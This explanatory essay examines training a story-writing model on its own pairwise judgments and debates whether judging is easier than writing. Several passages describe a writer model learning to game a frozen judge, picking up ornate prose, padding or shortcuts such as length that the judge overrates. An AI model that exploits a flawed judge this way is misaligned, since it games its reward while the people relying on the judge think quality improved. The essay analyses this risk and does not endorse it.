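Their method works as follows:

1. The writer model produces eight stories for a prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model compares every pair of stories on one criterion.
3. A story's reward on that criterion is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins.
4. The training program reinforces the stories with above-average rewards.
5. After 100 steps, the researchers add a second criterion, and then another every 100 steps until all 13 are in use.

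The first criterion is whether the story follows the prompt. Plot, character and tension come next, and originality comes last. Earlier criteria stay in the reward, but the newest one always gets half the weight. When k criteria are in use and k is at least 2, the weights are

$$w_{\text{newest}} = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad w_{\text{each earlier}} = \frac{1}{2(k-1)}$$

With three criteria, the newest counts for 1/2 and the other two for 1/4 each. Suppose a story wins 6 of its 7 comparisons on character, the newest criterion, 5 on following the prompt and 3 on plot. Its reward is

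$$\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{6}{7} + \frac{1}{4}\times\frac{5}{7} + \frac{1}{4}\times\frac{3}{7} \approx 0.71$$

With all 13 criteria in use, originality counts for 1/2 and each of the others for only 1/24.

Comparing stories with each other keeps the reward from rising for all of them at once. Each comparison has one winner, so the average reward in a group is always 0.5. If all eight stories use the same trick, none of them gains an advantage from it. The stories also can't all reach the maximum reward, where it would no longer distinguish them.

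But a trick still gives a story an advantage while only some of the stories use it. The judge is frozen, so its preferences never change. If it favors ornate prose, the writer model will learn to produce ornate prose. Comparisons don't protect against a judge that rates literary nonsense highly, as Heilig found GPT models do.

Judging one criterion at a time gives clearer feedback. A verdict on the whole story mixes 13 qualities, so a story with weak dialogue may win because its plot is lively. Motwani and colleagues calculate that if a criterion has weight α in the overall verdict, a close comparison of whole stories gives only about α² times as much information about that criterion as a comparison on it alone. With 13 equally weighted criteria, that is about 1/169 as much.

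Training requires many comparisons. By the last stage, each prompt needs 364 (28 pairs on each of 13 criteria). With one prompt per step, the full 1,300 steps need 254,800. The judge is as small as the writer, which helps keep the amount of compute manageable, and training took between one and three days.

### What the readers preferred

Three annotators judged 500 pairs of stories each, with one story in each pair from the trained model and one from the original model. All three were native English speakers with professional creative writing experience. The stories were in random order, and the annotators did not know which model wrote which. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, and their kappa was 0.548, which is moderate agreement but fairly high for overall judgments of writing.

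The annotators also answered six narrower questions about each pair, covering qualities such as plot, coherence and creativity. The trained model won 61.5% to 66.5% of the comparisons on each question, a smaller lead than it had overall. Small advantages on several qualities may have added up, or the annotators may have valued something that none of the questions covered.

Longer stories did not win noticeably more often, so the trained model had improved by these readers' standards, without human feedback or help from a stronger model during training. It is still a weak writer. In comparisons judged by GPT-5.2, it won 40.0% against Qwen3-8B, a model twice its size, up from 12.1% before training. The method worked better with larger models. The win rate against the original model rose from 54.6% for a version with 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% for one with 14 billion, which is still far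 smaller than the leading models of late 2026.

The researchers trained versions of the model with parts of the method removed to find out which parts mattered. GPT-5.2 compared each version's stories with the original model's and also scored them on a separate benchmark with 18 criteria.

| Training method | Win rate against the original model | Benchmark score (original model: 77.0) |
|---|---|---|
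| Fixed rubric, scores | 57.5% | 80.3 |
| Fixed rubric, scores, criteria dropped at random | 65.7% | 80.9 |
| Criteria added in sequence, scores | 55.7% | 79.6 |
| Fixed rubric, comparisons | 69.6% | 82.0 |
| Criteria added in sequence, comparisons | 73.9% | 80.9 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing scores with comparisons. Adding the criteria in sequence raised the win rate by another 4.3 points but slightly lowered the benchmark score. It did not help without comparisons. Each evaluation run used only 40 pairs of stories, judged seven times each, so a difference of 4 points could be chance.

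Three runs that introduced the criteria in random orders give better evidence that introducing them in sequence helps. They won 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0% of comparisons, all more than the fixed rubric with comparisons. They also did at least as well as the researchers' planned order, from plot to originality, so that order seems unnecessary. The weighting formula may not matter much either, since the win rate was 72.1% without it.

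Adding criteria in sequence mattered more for answers to health questions. With ordinary scores, it gave a gain of 13.4%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric and 14.6% for the full method. Motwani and colleagues think this is because a judge can check fairly reliably whether an answer lists a drug's side effects, so a score is already informative. A story's emotional resonance is harder to score in isolation, so a comparison helps more.

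### How the result depends on the judge

On another fiction benchmark, three judge models that were not used in the training each scored the stories against a rubric and, separately, compared them in pairs.

| Judge | Rubric score, original model | Rubric score, fixed rubric | Rubric score, full method | Pairs won by the full method against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45.4 | 48.5 | 50.1 | 69.3% |
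| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.2 | 55.0 | 58.1 | 65.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 40.8 | 41.1 | 40.0 | 59.2% |

Training with the full method raised the rubric score by 5 to 7 points when GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek graded the stories. Claude preferred the trained model's stories in most pairs, even though the rubric score it gave fell by 0.8, which alone would suggest that the training had done nothing or slightly harmed the stories.

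These two results can both be right. The fall is small, and with about 96 stories it may be due to chance. Scores also tend to miss small differences. The two tests also measured slightly different things. For the comparisons, the researchers cut each story to 4,000 characters and told the judge to reward stories that avoid clichés, showy vocabulary and too many metaphors. A model may have improved on those points without improving on the rubric as a whole.

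The choice of judge matters especially here because GPT-5.2, which was among the judges most favorable to the trained model, also judged the other two fiction benchmarks. Nothing in the setup makes the human readers share GPT-5.2's preferences, so the 70.5% result they gave the trained model against the original is the strongest evidence that the stories improved. But the readers didn't compare the new method with training on a fixed rubric, so the evidence that it produces better stories than that comes entirely from judge models.

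## What it means to say that judging is easier than writing

Motwani and colleagues trained a model to write better stories using its own judgments, on the premise that it could recognize a good story more easily than write one. This seems plausible, since most people can tell a funny joke from a flat one even though few can write good jokes. The claim that judging is easier than writing can mean at least three different things.

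| Sense | Claim | What the claim requires |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Checking a solution takes less work than finding one | A fixed test of what counts as a solution |
| Recognition | People know a good line when they see it | Only a response from a reader |
| Statistical | The texts a judge picks are better than the writer's average | A quality function, meaning a rule that gives every text a score |

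Training depends most directly on the statistical sense, because it can work with picks that are only better than the writer's average. Researchers can measure whether picks meet that standard once they choose a quality function, but the answer may depend on which reader's scores they use.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) classifies the gap by subject instead. A model has a factual gap if it confirms that Paris is the capital of France more reliably than it names the capital. A computational gap arises when a problem's solution is quicker to check than to find. The paper's example of an aesthetic gap is that people recognize the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to explain it, let alone write it. Factual and computational gaps can be measured against right answers, but aesthetic gaps are hard to measure objectively. Evidence of a gap in one subject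 therefore doesn't establish a gap in another.

### Recognizing a good line

Davidson and colleagues taught eight open models invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to answer "Is Hoibalbali the cure?" before they could answer "What is the cure?". When the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the answer collapsed, while their ability to confirm it declined more slowly. People have a similar experience when they recognize a name they couldn't recall.

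A fair comparison of judging and writing has to account for guessing. Someone who guesses will get about half of all yes-or-no questions right but will almost never guess the name of a cure, so Davidson and colleagues subtract the score that a judge could get by always giving the more common answer. The difficulty of judging also depends on how plausible the wrong answers are. "Banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". Similarly, a judge that can tell a Shakespeare sonnet from a greeting card may be unable to rank two competent sonnets.

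Recognition can also be mistaken. When the researchers replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer if asked for one, but confirmed both the new and old answers. An answer key exposes this error, but there is no key to show that a reader has mistaken a familiar line of poetry for a good one.

Judging, in the sense of recognizing good writing, is easy partly because a reader who says "I like this line" can hardly be wrong about liking it. Judging counts as a skill only if the reader's response matches something else, such as other readers' responses or the same reader's response a month later. Readers often disagree, so a strong feeling of recognition is weak evidence that others will share it.

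Shakespeare is also an awkward example because most readers already know his reputation, and Haverals and Martin found that author labels can sway people's choices. A better example is Davidson and colleagues' finding that language models can prefer a stronger model's text to their own without being able to match it. Even then, someone other than the judge has to establish which model writes better.

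### Checking against a fixed test

The computational sense comes from the theory of algorithms. A Sudoku puzzle can take an hour to solve, but checking a completed grid takes a minute. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class it can solve quickly. Most researchers believe the two classes differ, which would mean some problems are quick to check but slow to solve.

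Some writing tasks are easier to check than to do. Georges Perec's novel *La Disparition* (1969) never uses the letter e, which must have made it very hard to write. A computer can confirm almost instantly that the letter is missing, but that doesn't show whether the novel is any good.

A researcher could define a fixed test of quality, such as a score above 90 from a particular judge model. This changes the task, because the writer now needs only a text that passes, which may be easy to find. For example, GPT models gave Heilig's literary nonsense high ratings, and a program could easily generate more of it.

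How much easier judging is also depends on whether a person or a model does the work. A person might take two years to write a novel that someone else can read in ten hours. The difference is smaller for a model, and repeated judging can reverse it. In the last stage of Motwani and colleagues' training, the model writes each story once, but the judge processes it 91 times, once for each comparison. Language models process a word faster than they write one, but the judging may still require more computation than the writing.

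### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people usually think checking is easier than generating because their examples are biased. The complexity class NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it is unsurprising that checking a solution to one of these problems is easier than finding one.

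Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running. Such a program is easy to write, since it can just print "hello" and stop, but no algorithm can check, for every possible program, whether it will halt.

A commenter replied that most people's intuition comes from everyday experience, such as finding it easier to review a paper than to write one. The commenter compared Wentworth's example to asking someone for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Making a twelve-inch pile is easy, while checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments. But the customer can send that pile back and ask for a taller one. A customer who wants a program that halts can likewise reject any program that is too hard to assess.

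Another commenter, defending Wentworth's position, argued that a dishonest supplier will look for something that fools the customer and so won't seem borderline. The commenter added that reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried the death penalty. The first commenter answered that nobody would be competent to write papers either if including a mistake carried the same penalty.

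Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, which attributes the opposing view to Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. Wentworth thinks most household goods have flaws that buyers don't notice, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. For example, a badly placed screen gives people a sore neck, and they don't realize why. One commenter objected that this shows only that checking is hard. To show that checking is harder than making, Wentworth would have to argue that building a better refrigerator is easier than noticing what is wrong with the old one.

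The commenter is right that judging can be easier than writing without being easy. A reader may miss a novel's weak subplot and still be much better at choosing novels than at writing them. Judging is easier than writing for that reader, who still wouldn't be a safe judge for training. If a judge can't detect padding, a writer model can learn to pad, even if the judge is better at judging than the model is at writing.

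Another distinction in the thread is between finding a flaw and confirming one. A security hole in a program may be very hard to find but easy to confirm once someone points it out. Another commenter noted that confirming one flaw doesn't rule out others.

Only some flaws in fiction can be proved by pointing to the text. A critic can prove that a character's eyes change from blue to brown by showing the two pages. But if the critic finds the ending sentimental, a reader who was moved by it may reread it and still disagree.

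### Sending back a story when readers disagree

Deciding whether to send back a pile of sand based on whether it is taller than six inches works because everyone agrees what "taller" means and can see when a pile is close to the limit. With stories, people often disagree about what "better" means and about which cases are borderline.

Suppose a detective story never explains the murderer's motive. One reader finds this unsatisfying and sends the story back, so the writer adds a page of explanation. A second reader sends the revised story back because they dislike prose that explains too much, as did the trained writers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study. The revision made the story better by the first reader's standards but worse by the second's.

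Two readers can also disagree without either being in doubt, as when one gives a story 9 out of 10 and the other gives it 3. A rule that returns only doubtful cases would therefore miss some of the most divisive stories.

The commenter's solution works well when one person's opinion decides. A parent who asks a chatbot for a bedtime story can keep asking for another until one seems right. With several readers, someone has to decide whose objections count. Suppose each reader accepts 60% of drafts, independently of the others, and every reader has to accept the story:

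| Readers who must all accept | Share of drafts accepted | Average number of drafts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 21.6% | 4.6 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 165 |

The surviving drafts may be the least objectionable ones rather than anyone's favorites. If two readers want opposite things, no draft will survive. A majority vote avoids this deadlock, but it overrules the minority without resolving the disagreement.

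Another commenter suggested sending back any solution whose proof is too hard to check. Outside mathematics, the "proof" could be reasoning and citations. An editor can apply this rule to an essay by sending back every factual claim that lacks a source. The rule is less useful for a poem, because a poet may explain clearly why a line is moving and still leave the reader unmoved.

### Wei's five conditions

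In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. This "law" has five conditions, and contested writing meets some more fully than others.

| Condition | Meaning | Contested writing |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what good solutions are | Readers disagree |
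| Fast to verify | Checking a solution takes seconds | A judge model can score a story in seconds, but a person can't |
| Scalable to verify | Many solutions can be checked at once | Many copies of a judge model can run at once |
| Low noise | The check closely tracks quality | It depends whose idea of quality the check should track |
| Continuous reward | It is easy to rank many solutions to one problem | A judge can rank stories, but readers may rank them differently |

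Judge models make judging fast and scalable, but they don't make readers agree. Although Wei's first condition is named for objective truth, it requires only that readers agree. If all readers liked the same stories, a model could learn to write them even if nothing made the readers' taste correct. Training doesn't require complete agreement either. Motwani and colleagues' annotators sometimes disagreed, yet they still preferred the trained model's stories overall. Disagreement among readers seems to make training harder and its results more dependent on which readers are chosen, but it doesn't seem to make improvement impossible.

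Wei also gives examples where checking an answer is no easier than producing it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. If a student makes 30 factual claims in 40 minutes and each takes four minutes to check, the fact-checker needs two hours. A judge model that marks the essay in seconds without looking anything up relies on what it learned in training and on how plausible the essay sounds.

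Some of the work of judging can be done in advance. Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and good test cases do much the same for a program. A list of checked facts would help with essays on a set question. For stories, the nearest equivalent is a rubric, but readers can disagree about its criteria too.

### Why more acceptable answers help the writer

Open-ended tasks have many acceptable answers, which makes it easier to produce one. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, explain this with a deliberately crude method: produce texts at random and check each one until one passes. The average number of attempts is

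$$\frac{\text{number of possible texts}}{\text{number of acceptable texts}}$$

If one text in 1,000 is acceptable, this takes 1,000 attempts on average. If one in four is acceptable, it takes four.

Having many acceptable answers helps the writer but not the judge. Chandak and colleagues compare the task to darts: a bigger board is easier to hit, but it can still be hard to say where its edge is. A writer only has to produce one acceptable answer, while a judge may have to decide whether a borderline answer is acceptable.

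A task can have many acceptable answers and still be easy to judge. Half of all whole numbers are odd, and anyone can recognize an odd number from its last digit. The difficulty depends on how simple the boundary is between acceptable and unacceptable answers. "Write a poem of 14 lines" and "write a moving poem" both have countless acceptable answers, but only the first has a simple boundary.

When a question has only one right answer, judging can't be much harder than answering, because a judge that can solve the problem can work out the answer and compare. This method doesn't work when many answers are acceptable. A judge could write an excellent blog post about Hawaii and still not know whether a completely different post is good. If it rewards posts for resembling its own, it will reject good ones.

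Chandak and colleagues assume that each question has a definite set of correct answers, but readers differ in which stories they find acceptable. A conventional, competent story may satisfy most of them, so a writer can often produce something acceptable without knowing any particular reader's taste. A judge of a more unusual story needs to know whose taste to apply.

They also tested models on questions with known answers. Choosing the right answer from a list was much easier than producing it. But when a model had to judge each option separately, its accuracy was close to its accuracy at producing answers. The lower score partly reflects strict marking, since the model had to accept the right option and reject all the others to get a question right. If a model had an independent 95% chance of judging each option correctly, it would get a ten-option question right only about 60% of the time.

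Choosing from a list can also be easy because the options themselves contain clues to the answer. A small model trained only on the answer options, without the questions, picked the true answer 83% of the time on a test with two options per question, because it had learned features that tended to distinguish true answers from false ones. A judge that picks the better of two stories may be relying on similar shortcuts, such as length.

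### Applying a standard and writing it down

Someone who can judge individual cases may still be unable to describe all the acceptable ones. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in language models. (A different Chen team tested judges on long reports.) In one test, a model received a list of 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". It either judged the words one at a time or listed all those that fitted the rule.

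The researchers scored both tasks with F1, the measure that Saakyan and colleagues used for finding phrases. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, scores rose from 60 to 77 out of 100 for judging and from 26 to 48 for listing. The models scored about 99 when asked to write the rule as a short computer program, so the errors didn't come from misunderstanding the rule.

In that test, the models only had to restate a rule they had been given. They did much worse when they had to work out the standard from a description and examples. The tests they wrote for computer programs accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct programs, often because the models had invented requirements. The same models were fairly good at judging whether a program was correct, with F1 scores of 74 to 90.

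Most of these results come from models that answered without first reasoning at length. Letting GPT-5.1 reason nearly closed the gap on tasks with a simple rule, but reasoning did not reliably close it on the program tests.

Writing down what makes a story good is probably more like the program tests, because there is no simple rule to restate. A reader who can tell which of two stories is funnier may write "the ending should be surprising", which would exclude a joke that works because everyone sees the ending coming. None of these experiments involved taste, so they only suggest that the problem extends to fiction.

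Omissions are especially hard to catch. When models reviewed a list, they spotted wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. Someone reviewing criteria for fiction has the same difficulty, since they may not think of a criterion that nobody wrote down.

### Searching for something good and new

Motwani and colleagues argue informally that the gap is likely to be especially large in creative work. A writer has to search a vast number of possible texts for one that is good and new, and the need for novelty rules out many of the familiar solutions that are easiest to find. A judge is given the finished text and doesn't have to search. They also note that any judge can be turned into a writer by having it test one candidate after another, so the gap comes from the amount of searching required.

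If a plot has 20 turning points with ten options at each, a writer could have 10²⁰ possible plots to search, while the judge reads only one. But if the writer could recognize the best option at each turning point before moving on, 200 judgments would be enough. How much harder writing is than judging therefore depends on how well a writer can assess an unfinished story. Assessing an unfinished detective story is difficult because whether a clue in chapter two is good may depend on the solution.

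The argument also makes the judge's task look too easy. A judge can't tell whether a story is new without knowing what already exists. A story in which the narrator turns out to be the murderer may seem original to someone who has never heard of Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* (1926). To judge novelty, the judge also has to search, though through existing stories rather than possible ones.

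Language models have an advantage in recognizing borrowed material because developers train them on far more text than anyone could read. Davidson and colleagues' results also suggest that a model may recognize something it can no longer reproduce. But they tested single invented facts, and recognizing a borrowed plot with new characters and a new setting is a different task.

Writers also need to know earlier work to avoid repeating it. But a writer can produce something original by luck, while a judge who doesn't know the earlier work can only guess whether a new piece is original.

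It can be easy to confirm that a story is unoriginal but very hard to confirm that it is original. One earlier story with the same plot is enough to refute a claim of originality, and anyone can check that story once someone finds it. Failing to find one proves much less, just as failing to find a security hole in a program doesn't prove that the program has none.

A reader can avoid the search by reporting only whether the story felt new. But then a reader who knows Christie's novel and one who doesn't can give opposite reports, both accurate.

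## Measuring the gap when readers disagree

A model that picks the most original of four drafts may choose well for one reader and badly for another. Measuring the generator-verifier gap therefore starts with choosing a quality function, Q, to score the texts. Q could be one reader's rating, a panel's average rating or another model's score.

Motwani and colleagues define the gap as the difference between two averages. A model writes N texts for the same prompt and keeps the one it ranks highest, a procedure that researchers call best-of-N. Then

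$$\text{gap} = (\text{average } Q \text{ of the text picked from } N) - (\text{average } Q \text{ of a single text})$$

Q runs from 0 to 1. If a model's single stories average 0.60 and its picks average 0.66, the gap is 0.06. A model has a gap on Q if its picks average higher than its single stories for at least one value of N.

For N = 2, the gap is provably the product of two factors. The first is variety, the average difference in Q between two of the model's texts. The second is the judge's skill, which is how far its chance of picking the better text exceeds 50%, with larger differences in quality counting for more. For example, if two stories differ by 0.10 on average and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time however large the difference is, the gap is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02.

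Both factors depend on Q. If a reader finds all of a model's stories equally dull, the model has no gap for that reader, however well it judges for other people.

### Earlier measurements

Researchers measured similar gaps before Motwani and colleagues applied the idea to fiction. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) had models summarize what a passage says about a topic. A model wrote two summaries, and a judge picked one. The judge had learned to predict whether people would find fault with a summary. Hired readers rated the picks consistently better than single summaries, except when a model couldn't do the task at all.

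The readers were an imperfect standard. Some of them had written summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw, which other readers found 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they could see criticisms written by a model. Seeing such criticisms also lowered the average rating of the model's own summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Readers with and without help were in effect using different quality functions.

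Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Mind the Gap* by using questions with answer keys. Their Q is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model wrote 128 answers to each question, scored them and discarded those with low scores. The gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of all the original answers.

On trivia questions, the largest Qwen2 model was right 41% of the time, but its gap was less than one percentage point, apparently because checking an answer took the same knowledge as producing it. On small Sudoku puzzles, filtering out the solutions it rejected raised the same model's accuracy from 9% to 26%. Smaller Qwen2 models had almost no gap on these puzzles, so a model can gain little from checking its answers even when a task is computationally easier to check than to solve.

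On grade-school math problems, Song and colleagues also divided the gap by the room left for improvement, so a rise from 60% to 70% counts as 25%. With some scoring methods, this relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used to train the model. But when they repeatedly trained models on the models' own approved answers, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and the answers became less varied.

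### The best-of-N test on stories

Motwani and colleagues tested for a gap in fiction with two sizes of Qwen3, 4B and 8B. For each prompt, a model wrote N stories, compared every pair and picked the story that won most often. GPT-5.2 then compared this story with five others that the researchers had set aside for the same prompt. The picks won more than half of these comparisons from N = 2 upward. Their win rate rose with N and was higher for the 8B model than the 4B model at every N.

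The highest possible win rate depends on N. If Qwen3 ranked stories exactly as GPT-5.2 does, its pick from N stories would lose to another story only if that story was the best of all N + 1, which happens with probability 1/(N + 1). The pick would therefore win 67% of comparisons for N = 2, 80% for N = 4 and 89% for N = 8. A judge that agreed with GPT-5.2 only slightly would also tend to do better as N increased, but its win rate would stay much closer to 50%.

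The test is circular because GPT-5.2 supplies Q. It shows that Qwen3 and GPT-5.2 tend to prefer the same stories, which could be because both recognize good writing or because both like ornate prose. The 8B model's larger gap could mean that the model judges better, writes more varied stories, or has taste closer to GPT-5.2's.

A judge model's preferences can be a poor guide to what people like. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) collected 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, matched for correctness and length, along with people's choice of the better text in each pair. Prompted judge models agreed with those choices only 53.9% of the time.

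Another problem is that a gap is very easy to obtain. Song and colleagues point out that any positive correlation between the judge's weights and Q guarantees one. To see why, suppose the judge gives each text a weight w, and texts with higher weights are more likely to survive selection. Then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[wQ]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} - \mathbb{E}[Q] = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, Q)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

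The gap is positive whenever the covariance is positive, even if it is small. If readers slightly prefer stories with more dialogue, a program that counts quotation marks has a positive gap. Saunders and colleagues suspected a similar shortcut in their own judge, which may have recognized individual summary writers by their style and associated some of them with work that usually had faults.

A positive gap shows that a judge chooses better than chance among the available texts, but the size of the gap is more informative than its existence. Even a superb writer whose judgment is only slightly better than random would have a positive gap, so a gap alone doesn't show that judging is generally easier than writing.

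Motwani and colleagues can answer the circularity objection with their human study, in which annotators usually preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's. A preference shared only by Qwen3 and GPT-5.2 wouldn't explain that result. However, the annotators compared stories from the two models and never compared a story Qwen3 had picked with one it hadn't.

Successful training is only indirect evidence of a gap. After one round of training, some of Song and colleagues' models became more accurate than the answers they had learned from, because they had also learned the required answer format. A model that writes stories could similarly improve by learning to finish within the length limit.

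In a direct test, readers would compare the story a model picks from four drafts with another draft chosen at random, without knowing which is which. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. Each annotator in Motwani and colleagues' study judged 500 pairs, so this test would have taken less work than that study did.

### How the gain depends on the reader

A simple model shows how much the gap can change with the reader. It is only an illustration, since it assumes the judge's and the reader's scores jointly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

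Put both sets of scores on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let P be the judge's score for a draft, G the reader's score, and ρ the correlation between them. The reader's score then splits into a part that the judge's score predicts and a remainder Z that is unrelated to it:

$$G = \rho P + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\, Z$$

The judge picks the draft with the highest P. This tells us nothing about Z, which still averages zero among the picks. The average gain in the reader's score is therefore

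$$\text{gain} = \rho \times \mathbb{E}[\max \text{ of } N]$$

The second factor is the average of the highest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two drafts, 1.03 for four, 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for 16. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) proves this formula and confirms it by simulation. The formula implies that extra drafts are an inefficient substitute for a better judge. A judge with ρ = 0.5 needs about 31 drafts to match the gain a perfect judge gets from four.

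Suppose readers share some taste but also have individual preferences, and any two of them correlate at 0.2. Each reader then correlates with the shared taste at √0.2 ≈ 0.45. If the judge correlates with the shared taste at 0.8 and its scores are unrelated to individual preferences, its correlation with one reader is 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36. Picking the judge's favorite of four drafts then raises the shared score by 0.82 standard deviations on average, but a single reader's score by only 0.37.

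Two groups of readers can even have gaps in opposite directions. Suppose a judge's scores correlate at +0.4 with lay readers' scores and at −0.2 with experts'. These figures are invented, but trained writers and lay readers have preferred different imitations of famous authors. The last column of the table gives the chance that the reader prefers the judge's pick to a new draft from the same model.

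| Whose scores supply Q | Correlation with the judge | Gain with four drafts | Pick beats a new draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste shared by all readers | 0.80 | +0.82 | 74% |
| One reader | 0.36 | +0.37 | 60% |
| Lay readers | 0.40 | +0.41 | 62% |
| Experts | −0.20 | −0.21 | 44% |

The last two rows use the same judge, drafts and picks. The judge has a gap for lay readers, but experts would be better off with a draft chosen at random. The difference between the two groups grows with more drafts. With 16 drafts, lay readers gain 0.71 and experts lose 0.35.

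Training could have the same effect. Motwani and colleagues prove that, in an idealized version of reinforcement learning, a small enough training step raises average Q if the gap for N = 2 is positive. By the same argument, it lowers average Q if the gap is negative. Training a writer with the judge in the table would therefore make its writing better by lay readers' standards and worse by experts'.

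Averaging the two groups hides this conflict. If the panel is half lay readers and half experts, the average score rises by 0.10. If fewer than a third are lay readers, it falls. Averaging also treats one standard deviation as equally important to both groups, which may be wrong if one group has strong preferences and the other hardly cares.

The formula needs the correlation among drafts that one model wrote for one prompt. A correlation from a benchmark of mixed texts will usually be higher, because those texts are easier to tell apart.

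Real scores may not be normal either, and Reddy and Karmakar found errors in both directions. In one test, a program judged other programs by surface features. Its picks improved until N was about 512 and then got worse. By N = 2,048, they scored 0.10, barely above the 0.08 of a random program, while picking by running the programs gave 0.83. But in another test on programming tasks, language models whose scores correlated with correctness at only about 0.12 achieved 74% of a perfect judge's result with 32 candidates. They ranked the best candidates well even though their scores matched correctness poorly overall.

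When a judge chooses among thousands of fiction drafts, the one it ranks highest may be the one that benefits most from the judge's weaknesses. A judge that overrates literary nonsense is more likely to pick some when it has more drafts to choose from.

The formula works with any choice of Q, so it can't settle whose scores should count. There are at least four possible answers.

### No gap without an objective standard

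One answer is that nobody should speak of a gap between judging and writing fiction. Saunders and colleagues note that their definitions assume access to a ground truth, and Song and colleagues use questions with known answers. Saying that a model "judges better than it writes" suggests that its judgments reflect facts about the stories. If no fact makes one story better than another, the judge has only matched someone's preferences. A researcher who took this view would not have mistaken agreement between Qwen3 and GPT-5.2 for evidence of good judgment.

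But the definition requires only a Q that researchers can measure independently of the judge. Whether most of a magazine's subscribers prefer story A to story B is a factual question, and a judge can get it wrong even if the subscribers' taste is neither right nor wrong. Saunders and colleagues measured their gap on summaries this way, with human readers as the standard.

This answer is right about claims that don't name a Q. For example, "This model is better at judging stories than at writing them" can't be true or false until someone says whose scores count.

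### A stated readership

Researchers can instead name a group of readers and use its average score as Q. The gap then has a definite value that other researchers can check. This suits publishers of children's books or romance novels, who already have an audience in mind.

Some evidence suggests that readers fall into groups with different priorities. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, combined five published datasets covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. For each reader, they trained a small statistical model to predict which of two texts the reader would prefer, using 17 measurable features such as sentence length and changes in emotion. They then grouped readers by the features that mattered most to these predictions. One group, mostly lay readers, prioritized readability and rich language. The other, mostly experts, cared more about the development of themes,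 rhetorical variety and the story's emotional course.

Readers may fall into two groups partly because they read different texts. Each collection used only one kind of reader, so lay readers and experts never judged the same texts. For example, one collection had business students rate movie synopses written by people or by a small language model, while another had experts judge stories from *The New Yorker* alongside AI-written ones. The method also records how much a feature matters to a reader, but not whether the reader wants more or less of it. Two readers who both care about sentence length look alike, even if one prefers long sentences and the other prefers short ones.

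The main objection to using a stated readership is that someone has to decide who belongs to it, and its members still disagree. A general-purpose chatbot, for example, has no obvious readership. Lay readers in the study of author imitations agreed with one another only slightly more than chance. A judge could have a large gap on such readers' average score and still help each of them very little, as in the example where the gain fell from 0.82 to 0.37.

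A narrower Q may help. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026), which covers creative work such as advertising images, hypothesizes that reviewers will agree on some criteria and disagree on others. It predicts that models will differ in how reliably they meet shared standards, such as following the prompt, and in how well they support different creative directions. If the same is true of stories, a readership might have one clear gap for following the prompt but several conflicting gaps for style.

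### Qualified critics

David Hume's essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757) offers a reason to prefer some readers to others. Hume accepted that beauty depends on people's responses but denied that all responses are equally good. He defined the standard of taste as the joint verdict of true critics, who have good sense and fine perception, are practiced in judging, have compared many works, and are free from prejudice.

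Hume's best argument is a story adapted from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask and call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds a key on a leather thong at the bottom. The men had noticed something real that others missed. An expert reader may likewise notice that a character's sudden kindness has no cause in the plot, and others may see it once the expert points it out.

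Good critics are hard to identify. If they are the people who admire good stories, we need to know which stories are good before we can choose the critics. Choosing critics by their training avoids this circularity but may select only people who learned the same taste. When critics disagree over whether an ending is moving or sentimental, no physical evidence can show who is right, as the key in the cask did for Hume's wine tasters. Hume also looked to works that readers had admired for centuries, but we can't apply that test to a draft a model has just written.

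Even ideal critics might disagree. Hume accepted that two people's tastes could differ without either being at fault, because of their temperaments or the periods and countries they lived in. He suggested that a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. A reader who doesn't share the critics' taste can also ask why that taste should decide which story they receive.

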